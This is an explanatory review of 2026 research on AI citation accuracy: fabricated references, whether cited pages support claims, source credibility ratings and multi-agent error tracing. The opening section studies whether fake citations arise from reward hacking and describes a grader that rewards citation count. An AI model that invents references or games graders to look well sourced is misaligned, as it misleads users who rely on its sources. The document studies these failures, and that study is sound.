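Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation more directly, by comparing models before and after post-training. He first prepared 900 questions about US court cases, academic papers and medical research, and then registered his hypotheses and analysis publicly before he queried any model. The questions fell into three groups of 300:

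- Known: the right citation exists and is famous.
- Obscure: the right citation exists, but other works have cited it fewer than 50 times.
- Unanswerable: no correct citation exists, because Naboulsi made up the work in question and searched several databases to confirm that nothing like it existed.

He put these questions to 12 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. They came from two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, all open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each of these three families had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three later versions. The first was trained on example answers, the second was also trained on preferences between answers, and the third was the finished release.

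Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third told the model to say so if it was not certain that a source existed. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources, to separate the effect of requesting citations from that of requesting a longer answer. This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

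On the obscure questions, post-training raised the estimated fabrication rate from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the finished ones. Base models rarely cite anything, so their low rate isn't evidence that they cite accurately. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished version.

The incentive explanation does not fit the timing of the increase well. In all three families, at least 60% of the rise had happened by the end of training on example answers, when the model learns by imitation and nobody ranks its output. A model that imitates answers full of references may learn to supply references without learning which ones exist. Training on preferences then added 12 to 16 points, so rewards may also contribute. The final stage added almost nothing.

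Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions. He reasoned that a model can't recall the right citation for either an obscure or an unanswerable question, so a difference between the two would point to something other than memory. The predicted pattern did not appear in the first 12 checkpoints, but he had planned to use 23, and 12 gave him only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. After seeing this result, he added three more checkpoints under a rule he fixed before collecting their answers. With 15, the chance of detection was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from his prediction.

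The null result counts against the specific hypothesis, but less strongly against the incentive explanation in general. A grader who never checks references would reward an invented one equally on known, unanswerable and obscure questions. The simplest form of the explanation therefore predicts a rise on all three kinds of question, which is what Naboulsi found.

The prompts produced the clearest result:

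| Checkpoints | Fabrication, bare question | Fabrication, two citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models (first 12 checkpoints) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models (first 12) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base models (all 15) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained models (all 15) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations roughly doubled fabrication in post-trained models but did not raise it in base models on average. The change was 47.8 points greater for post-trained models than for base models across 12 checkpoints, and 41.5 points greater across 15. Fabrication did rise in one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as it did in post-trained models. Naboulsi added that model later and does not know why its rate rose.

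The increase is only partly due to longer answers having more room for citations. In the first 12 checkpoints, post-trained models invented references in 45% of answers when asked for several paragraphs, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations.

The number of citations matters more. If a model invents 30% of its references, an answer with one reference has a 30% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two has a 51% chance. This arithmetic explains part of the increase. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in each answer, the interaction shrank a good deal but did not disappear.

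He also built a simple grader that scored only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the finished OLMo model's answer above the base version's in 86% of pairs. This preference almost vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so the grader was rewarding quantity. A poorly designed grader could therefore favour models that fabricate more, though this result does not show that any developer used one.

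### How far to trust the numbers

The study's measurements are weaker than its design. Naboulsi looked up each citation in databases, then had a language model with web search judge those the databases did not confirm. He checked 150 citations by hand, including 60 that the model had called fabricated, and found that 48 of those 60 were fabricated. He labelled all 150 himself, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

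The hand check also showed that 8 of 20 citations the databases had "confirmed" were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the "confirmed" citations, and the figures above include that correction. Under his original procedure, the interaction on 12 checkpoints is 33.5 points instead of 47.8, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length is 13 points instead of 28. Both effects remain, but their size depends heavily on how the citations are checked.

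The judge also became stricter as the work went on. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of questions and models had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected the training stages differently. In one test, he found that it affected prompts unevenly, but the difference was confined to the prompt that let the model admit uncertainty. The drift therefore casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between asking for citations and not asking.

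The results also come only from open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), tested without web search. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their chatbots, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

### The case for plain obedience

Instruction-following could explain Naboulsi's main result even if training never rewarded fake references. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model told to "give at least two citations", with nothing to look up and little in memory, will invent them, just as the models in the study by Zhao, Tang and Qian invented papers from the right years. Most base models don't follow instructions well, so the request has less effect on them. Naboulsi accepts that his design can't rule this out. His control prompt separates the effect of asking for citations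 from the effect of length, but he can't use it to tell whether models invent references because training rewarded fake ones or because they are following the instruction.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward. They could train two copies of one base model on the same example answers, then reward one copy for any citation and the other only for citations of real sources. If the first copy fabricated more on the same prompts, the reward would be responsible. Until someone runs this test, obedience combined with poor memory seems the simpler explanation, since it also accounts for the large rise before any preference training.

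### What follows for a designer

If models invent references because their memory is limited, the remedy is to let them look references up, especially for recent papers and specialised subjects. A larger model will retain more of the famous literature, but obscure papers will still appear only a few times in its training data.

If models invent references because training rewards them for looking well sourced, giving them search is not enough, since they may still invent one when the search finds nothing useful. Developers also have to change the grading so that a reference earns credit only after a person or program has confirmed that it exists, and an honest "I found no source" scores better than a fake reference.

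One of Naboulsi's side experiments suggests that a system might also detect fabricated citations as a model writes them. He trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the smaller Tülu 3 model to tell the model's fabricated citations from its real ones. Given one of each from questions not used in training, the classifier would pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on true and false statements in general did no better than chance. The result comes from one small model and doesn't show that the model "knows" it is making something up.

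If models invent references because the prompt asks for them, the designer can change the prompt. It should not demand a minimum number of references, and it should explicitly allow the model to give none. With Naboulsi's prompt that allowed uncertainty, fabrication across base and post-trained models together fell from 29% to 8% on obscure questions and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones. These figures are approximate because the judge drifted, but the drop is large. The share of answers with citations also fell, from 68% to 32%, so users would probably lose some real references too.

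It would be a mistake to stop asking for sources altogether. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the trade-off is plausible. An evaluator can look up a fake reference in a few minutes but has nothing to look up when a claim has no reference. A test that counts only fake references would therefore give a better score to a chatbot that makes the same doubtful claims and cites nothing.

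## Checking that a source supports the claim

Looking up a citation in an index can show that the work exists, but not whether it supports the claim. Checking support requires reading the source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. A long answer may have dozens of cited sentences, so researchers usually leave most of this reading to a language model.

### From an answer to a verdict

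The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the source that the answer cites for it.
3. Fetch the source and extract its text.
4. Have a judge, either a person or a model, decide whether the text supports the claim.

Researchers match claims to sources in different ways, and the choice affects the score. Suppose an answer has three sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a link to all the uncited sentences before it, so it would count one supported claim and two unsupported ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation only to the nearest claim, so it would count one supported claim and two uncited ones. The support rate among cited claims would be 33% under the first rule and 100% under the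 second.

A citation can lead to a relevant page that supports only part of the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI research system's statement that the accounting firm PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The citation leads to PwC's press release about the investment, which confirms the $1 billion but does not include the percentage. An evaluator who checked only that the link opened and the page was about the right subject would pass the citation. One who required support for the whole sentence would fail it, and one who split the sentence into two facts would pass the $1 billion and fail the percentage.

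The system had found the percentage in a LinkedIn post and another PwC article but hadn't linked to either. An "unsupported" claim, meaning one that the cited page doesn't back, may therefore still be true. On average, though, unsupported claims are less accurate. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 on a five-point scale of factual accuracy when the adjacent link supported them and 2.84 when no page from the search did.

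A source can also support a claim that is no longer true. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, giving the date as August 8, 2026. The model answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

### Fourteen models writing research reports

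Onweller and colleagues tested deep research agents, which are models that run many searches and then write a long report with links. They drew 130 questions from two existing collections and compared 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A model judged the topic and the facts. Here are eight of the 14:

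| Model | Links that opened | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

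For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who just clicks a few links to see where they lead will therefore trust the citations too much. The three open models did worse overall, and produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of questions.

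Small differences between models mean little because each model probably answered only about 30 questions. The success rates Onweller and colleagues report, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of one thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below the older Opus 4.5, a large gap, but this test alone is not enough evidence that Anthropic's models got worse at citing.

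### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one use of an outside tool, such as running a search or opening a page. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
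| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The reported average drop of about 42% is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points and Opus 4.6 by 22. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The average isn't very informative because the two models differ so much.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: a model confuses more facts when it has more pages to combine. This is plausible, but other things probably changed too. A model that can search more may write more detailed claims, which are more likely to include something the source doesn't support. It may also merge facts from several pages into one sentence and link to only one of them, as in the PwC example. GPT-5.4 lost more than half of its 62 points between 2 and 10 calls, which seems early for overload. It lost another 20 between 100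 and 150 calls, after hardly changing between 50 and 100, but a repeat run might not show that last drop.

Reading more of each page may help more than finding additional pages. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a test of this on a small research agent, in which the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58% when the agent had more of each source's text.

Chatbots often read very little before answering. In 54% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions could explain some of that gap, but a more controlled test had a similar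 result. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page in the results, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

### What the judge reads, and what counts as failure

The 39% to 77% range depends on the judge as well as the models. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before asking the judge about the page's topic. They do not state how much text the judge received when it checked the facts. If the same limit applied, a claim from later in a long page would have failed even though the page supported it. The opening of a government report is usually enough to show its subject but not to confirm a figure on page 30, so this limit alone could produce high relevance scores and low support scores.

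Zhang and colleagues show how much a judge's verdict can depend on what it reads. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions. The models had to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. The judge first received only the claim and its quotations. If these only partly supported the claim, a model then searched the full sections for the missing evidence.

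| Model | Claims the quotations fully supported | Claims supported after searching the full sections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 88.4% |

In one case, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the week, so a clinician could not confirm from the quotation when to start. The 37.1% figure is useful for this reason, but it does not show that Opus 5 made up the other 63% of its claims.

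The second column is also the best evidence on what newer models can do. Of the 14 models, 11, including the six in the table, had support for 82% to 93% of their claims. The other three, all small, had support for only 29% to 43%. The conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were known to be there, which isn't guaranteed when a chatbot searches the open web.

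Evaluations also differ in how they score a fact that the page doesn't mention. Onweller and colleagues give it 0, as they do when the page contradicts the fact or the judge is uncertain. Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicts the answer. By that definition, failure rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 9.4% for the small model Qwen3-8B when all models had the same search results. Their questions were also much simpler, often asking only for a name or a number. These figures and those of Onweller and colleagues can both be right, because cited pages fail to mention a fact far more often than they contradict it. An evaluation should report the two separately, because a reader needs another source if the fact is missing, but if the page contradicts it, either the answer or the page is wrong.

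The last thing to establish is whether the judge agrees with people. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The checks vary a good deal, as a comparison with the largest study, by Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, shows:

| Study | Text the judge received | Score for an absent fact | Check against people |
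|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Web page, length not stated | Unsupported | 50–100 judgments reviewed, no agreement rate |
| Seo and colleagues | Up to 50,000 characters of the page | Failure if the page has little or no support | 200 citations, three people, kappa 0.86 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quotations only, at first | Partly or wholly unsupported | 70 claims, two people, kappa 0.81 and 0.86 |
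| Hirsch and colleagues | Text the system itself had received | Unsupported | 50 sentences, same verdict on 76% |
| Walters and colleagues | Saved copy of the page | Not a failure | A person confirmed every unfaithful citation |

Onweller and colleagues used their manual review to adjust the judge, but they don't report how often the judge and human reviewers agreed. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the unsupported claims a person would also have rejected. Their finding that sources are relevant far more often than they support the claim is probably right, since other researchers find similar gaps, but their exact percentages are the least reliable in the table.

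### Structural citation failures

Seo and colleagues asked ten chatbots with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They were able to judge 761,495 citations, scoring whether each source supported the claim, whether its type suited the subject, and whether its purpose suited the question. A personal blog cited on a medical question fails the second test, and a sales page cited on a factual question fails the third. The researchers call these failures structural because the source is real and the link works, so the reader sees no obvious sign of a problem.

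Of the citations, 30.6% failed on claim support, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. Only 0.42% failed on all three, almost exactly the share expected if the failures were unrelated, so an evaluator can't substitute one check for another. Of GPT-5's citations, just 8.0% failed on suitability but 42.3% failed on support. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite pattern, with 30.1% failing on suitability and 12.3% on support.

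The 30.6% leaves out some serious errors. The support scale runs from 5 (everything in the sentence is in the source) to 1 (nothing is), and only scores of 1 and 2 count as failures. A sentence that reverses what the source reports gets a 3 and passes, on the reasoning that a reader could find the claim in the source in some form. But a reversed finding is surely worse for the reader than a missing one. Few citations fell in the middle of the scale, so counting them as failures would probably not change the total much.

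A more serious weakness in the comparison between companies is that the text being checked was not selected the same way for each. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues judged the last two sentences before each link, so a link meant to support only the second sentence could fail because of the first. Anthropic's and Google's systems avoid this problem because they return text already matched to a source. For Anthropic, the researchers list a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's search tool holds a quotation from the web page, not the model's own sentence. If they compared this quotation with the page it came from, Claude would have passed almost automatically. Its 12% to 13% failure rate seems too high for word-for-word quotations, which is evidence that they did not do this, but the method needs clarifying before anyone uses the ranking to choose a chatbot.

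Five models appear in both large studies, and at least three of them got very different results in the two. Seo and colleagues found that 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations didn't support the claim, while Onweller and colleagues found that 41% didn't. The figures were 12% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45% and 61% for GPT-5 Mini. Both Claude models did better than GPT-5 Mini in both studies. Onweller and colleagues think that citing more goes with a higher failure rate, but Seo and colleagues found that the rate fell from 34% in answers with up to five citations to 28% in those with more than 20.

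The researchers could not retrieve 42% of the web addresses, mostly because sites blocked their software or the document was a PDF. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums were especially hard to retrieve. That makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but nobody knows whether claims that cite the missing pages are better or worse supported than the rest.

### Earlier tests

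SourceCheckup, an automated tool built by Wu and colleagues, was an early large-scale test of whether sources support the claims in medical answers. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the tool generates medical questions, splits each answer into statements and compares every statement with the sources. An early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

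*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports published results from 2025 in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The first range looks worse mainly because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. A designer looking for weak claims needs the rate for individual statements, while someone deciding whether readers can use an answer without checking it needs the rate for whole responses.

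*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by CJR in March 2025, reports a test of whether AI search tools can identify the source of a text. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. People often cite these results as if they measured claim support, but a claim-support test starts with a source and checks whether it backs a sentence, so a tool could do well on that test despite doing badly on this one.

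In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers cited links that led to error pages. Onweller and colleagues later found that links from the major companies' newer models worked at least 94% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, but broken links seem to have become a much smaller problem, while citations that don't support the claims remain a large one.

In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists evaluated AI assistants' responses and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant. These figures are only loosely comparable with the others in this section because "sourcing" covered more than whether a source supported the claim. They do show that high failure rates are not just a product of automated judges.

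### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer can't tell from a low support rate what to repair. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own instructions. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact can lose its source at any of these steps.

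The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. When a sentence in the final report was unsupported, they checked the orchestrator first. If its sentence matched the notes it had received and kept their citations, they checked the agent that wrote the notes, and so on until they found the error. They separated invented content from three kinds of citation mistake: relying on a note that had no citation, dropping the citation, and keeping only some of the citations needed. The researcher agent made the last kind of mistake in the PwC sentence.

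They applied the method to three open-source systems, using 20 questions:

| System | Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. Better handling of links would fix many of AI-Q's errors but very few of TrajectoryKit's.

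The orchestrator's share of the errors is probably too high, because the search works backwards from each error and stops at the first faulty agent. If a researcher agent makes up a fact and the orchestrator then drops the fact's link, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from its notes, yet only 14.8% of the final errors were traced to it. Some of its faulty sentences never reached the report, but others may have been counted as the orchestrator's errors.

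Agents made far fewer mistakes when they worked on one page at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher agent's notes. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation worked about as well, raising the share to 69.6%. Neither change noticeably lowered the quality of the reports. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so part of the five-point gain may be due to chance. Still, a developer can try the second change by adding one sentence to a prompt.

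## Judging whether a web source is reliable

Confirming that a page exists and contains a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. That depends partly on the source, and discussions of sources often confuse popularity, reputation and accuracy. Popularity is how many people visit, follow or link to a site. Reputation is what informed people think of the publisher's record. Accuracy is whether this page is right about this claim. A national statistics office has an excellent reputation and few readers, Reddit has a huge readership and a mixed reputation, and either can be right or wrong about a particular figure.

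Readers need accurate sources, but checking accuracy means researching each claim from scratch. Evaluators therefore usually measure a source's reputation instead, hoping that reputable sources are accurate. Chatbots tend to cite popular sites, but popularity is a poorer guide to accuracy than reputation.

### Rating whole sites

The easiest method is to look up the site in a list of ratings. The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates news and information outlets, and its list covers about 8,000 domains (site addresses such as bbc.co.uk). *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5, the search-based chatbot Perplexity and the Chinese service Qwen Chat.

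The researchers chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put every claim to each assistant in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who already believed it. They classified some unrated sites themselves, counting, for example, government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and left the rest out of the calculation. If an answer cites ten sites, and six are credible, one mixed, one unreliable and two still unrated, its credibility rate is six out of eight, or 75%, and its non-credibility rate is one out of eight, or 12.5%.

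| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Perplexity had the lowest rate on both measures. It also cited the fewest sources, which gave it fewer chances to cite a bad one. GPT-5's non-credibility rate was about three times Perplexity's, but its conversations were more than four times as likely to include a disinformation site.

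The choice of claims probably raised all the credibility rates. Each claim came from a fact-checking article, so there was at least one good page for the assistants to find. Fact-checking sites supplied 35% of Perplexity's citations and 24% of GPT-5's, but the assistants could not cite a fact-check on a question that no fact-checker has covered.

Source quality clearly varied by subject. On the war in Ukraine, 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated sources were non-credible, compared with 1.3% on health. In answers about the war, Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sites across the four assistants, roughly three quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. GPT-4o's non-credible rate was also higher when the user seemed to believe the claim (2.7%, against 1.8%), but the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 cited better sources in the 58 conversations where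 it switched itself to a slower "thinking" mode, with a credibility rate of 86%, compared with 70% otherwise. The switch was automatic, so the questions in those conversations may also have differed.

A domain rating is quick and repeatable, and anyone can check it. But it gives the same score to everything a publisher puts out, including news reports, opinion columns and articles with errors. Leaving out unrated sites creates another gap, because an unrated site may belong to a small medical society or be a new page selling a supplement. Qwen Chat had the highest share of unrated sources, so its credibility rate covers a smaller share of the sources its users saw.

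Highly rated sources don't guarantee accurate answers either. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of three chatbots in October 2023, found that sites directly affiliated with the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references on the war in Ukraine, while about 60% were sources such as Western news media and non-governmental organisations. Yet 36% of Perplexity's answers disagreed at least partly with what three experts had established. Reputable articles often repeat false claims to refute them, and the model may have picked up the claims without the refutations. Perplexity has changed a great deal since then, but rating domains would still not detect this kind of error.

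### Scoring each page

The alternative is to grade the page itself. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, collected 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. The systems were eight language models with search, ordinary Google search, and three search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). The questions included shopping requests, claims to verify, debate topics, posts from the question site Quora and factual puzzles that take several steps. A language model then gave each page a mark from 1 to 5 on eight measures. A page gets full marks for:

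- Relevance, if it answers the question and the reader needs no further search.
- Factual accuracy, if it supports its claims with primary sources.
- Neutrality, if it has a clinical tone and includes several viewpoints.
- Freshness, if somebody has updated it in roughly the past year.
- Author accountability, if it names an author whose credentials a reader can check.
- Ownership, if the site discloses who runs it, who funds it and how to reach them.
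- Domain authority, if it belongs to a government, a university, a major news outlet or a long-established brand.
- Layout, if no intrusive advertising gets in the way.

The first three measures count one and a half times as much as the others, and the total is out of 100. Relevance, freshness and layout therefore make up about 37% of the score, although a page can do well on all three and still be wrong. Domain authority measures reputation, much like the ratings Vykopal and colleagues used. Every government or university site automatically gets a 5 for it.

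Even "factual accuracy" mostly measured how well a page cited its evidence. The judge received the page's text, and its instructions don't include looking up the claims. It could recognise some falsehoods without looking them up, but a page that misreads ten government reports and links to all of them could still do very well.

Two graduate students graded 45 of the pages by hand. The judge's marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. The researchers had also used these 45 pages to choose the judge's worked examples, so its errors on other pages may well be larger. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 points, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8. GPT-5 would probably still come first with a different judge, but the order of those ten could easily change.

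### Why the two rankings disagree

Perplexity ranked first of four in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, but its Sonar Pro model ranked tenth of 12 in SourceBench. The marks for each measure show where it lost ground:

| SourceBench measure | GPT-5 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Perplexity's rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author accountability | 4.43 | 4.22 | 3 |
| Layout | 4.02 | 3.64 | 3 |
| Domain authority | 4.74 | 4.18 | 5 |
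| Relevance | 3.92 | 3.69 | 7 |
| Freshness | 4.49 | 4.36 | 8 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.77 | 4.08 | 10 |
| Ownership | 4.79 | 3.81 | 12 |
| Neutrality | 4.55 | 3.62 | 12 |

Perplexity came fifth on domain authority, the measure closest to a domain rating. Neutrality and ownership lowered its total most. An opinion column in a respected newspaper gets the newspaper's rating in one study but a low mark for neutrality in the other. Jin and colleagues suspect that Perplexity relies too much on opinionated pages. If so, it would be citing reputable publishers but sometimes choosing their more opinionated work.

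A low mark for neutrality isn't always a fault, though. The top mark requires several viewpoints, so a source can score higher by presenting false balance on a settled question.

The different questions explain less of the gap between the two studies' results than one might expect, because Perplexity also ranked tenth on SourceBench's claim-verification questions, which are the most like the claims in the other study.

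GPT-5's results are harder to explain. It had the lowest share of credible sources in one study and the highest mark for domain authority in the other, although the two methods are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. The difference may come from the number of sources, since GPT-5 cited 20 per conversation in the first study, while the systems in SourceBench averaged about three per question. If a chatbot relies most on its best sources, counting all the others too will make it look worse. The two studies also used different prompts and, at least for Perplexity, different products. Vykopal and colleagues tested the public website, while SourceBench tested Sonar Pro, a model for developers. Nobody has run both methods on the same answers, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

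### Better search or a better model

Jin and colleagues also tested whether good sources come from the model or the search tool. They took two versions of DeepSeek V3.2, one that reasons step by step before answering and one that doesn't, and paired each with the search tools that had scored highest (Gensee) and lowest (Tavily).

| Model | With Gensee | With Tavily |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 75.99 | 70.09 |
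| Reasoning model | 74.10 | 75.82 |

The simpler model with the better search tool scored 0.17 points out of 100 higher than the reasoning model with the worse one. Jin and colleagues conclude that good search can replace advanced reasoning "and even outperforms it", but a margin that small is effectively a tie. Applying the study's stated weights to the eight marks it reports for each combination reverses the order, giving 85.4 for the simpler model and 85.6 for the reasoning model. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, which makes the better search tool.

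In the rest of the table, a better search tool raised the simpler model's score by almost six points, and switching to the reasoning model with the worse tool raised it by about as much. In one shopping example, Tavily, the worse tool, returned pages that covered only one of the buyer's requirements. The simpler model accepted them, while the reasoning model detected the gap and searched again. Combining the reasoning model with the better tool, Gensee, was no better than using either alone, perhaps because Gensee already does some reasoning. A developer with a simple model has good reason to spend money on search, but this experiment doesn't show that search matters more than the model.

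### Which source a model follows

A search often returns pages that contradict each other, and the model has to follow one of them. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), suggested that models paid little attention to signs of quality. The researchers built a collection called ConflictingQA from questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing yes and another arguing no, and recorded which one its answer followed. Adding scientific references to a passage had little effect or made it less persuasive, but adding a sentence at the top to say that the text was about the question made it considerably more persuasive.

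That study is now dated because it used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. It also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could judge a passage by its wording but weren't told directly who had published it. Researchers have since tested the effect of the source itself.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, places and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. Because everything was fictional, the models had nothing to recall and neither version was more accurate. The researchers first measured how likely the model was to pick each version with no source named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured again. If a model's probability of choosing version A rises from 50% to 62% when A is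 attributed to a government agency and B to a private person, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

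Repeating a claim overturned the ranking, but attributing it to more people did not. When a social media user's version appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even if both copies came from the same account. The average shift was 30 points. When the researchers instead named two different accounts above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version, and the average shift was only 6 points.

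This is a serious weakness in a chatbot that searches the web, where dozens of sites may copy one press release or rumour. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues reduced the problem in one small model by training it further. Their test was also artificial in using multiple-choice answers and no step-by-step reasoning. A current chatbot might notice that two passages are identical, but somebody would have to test that before relying on it.

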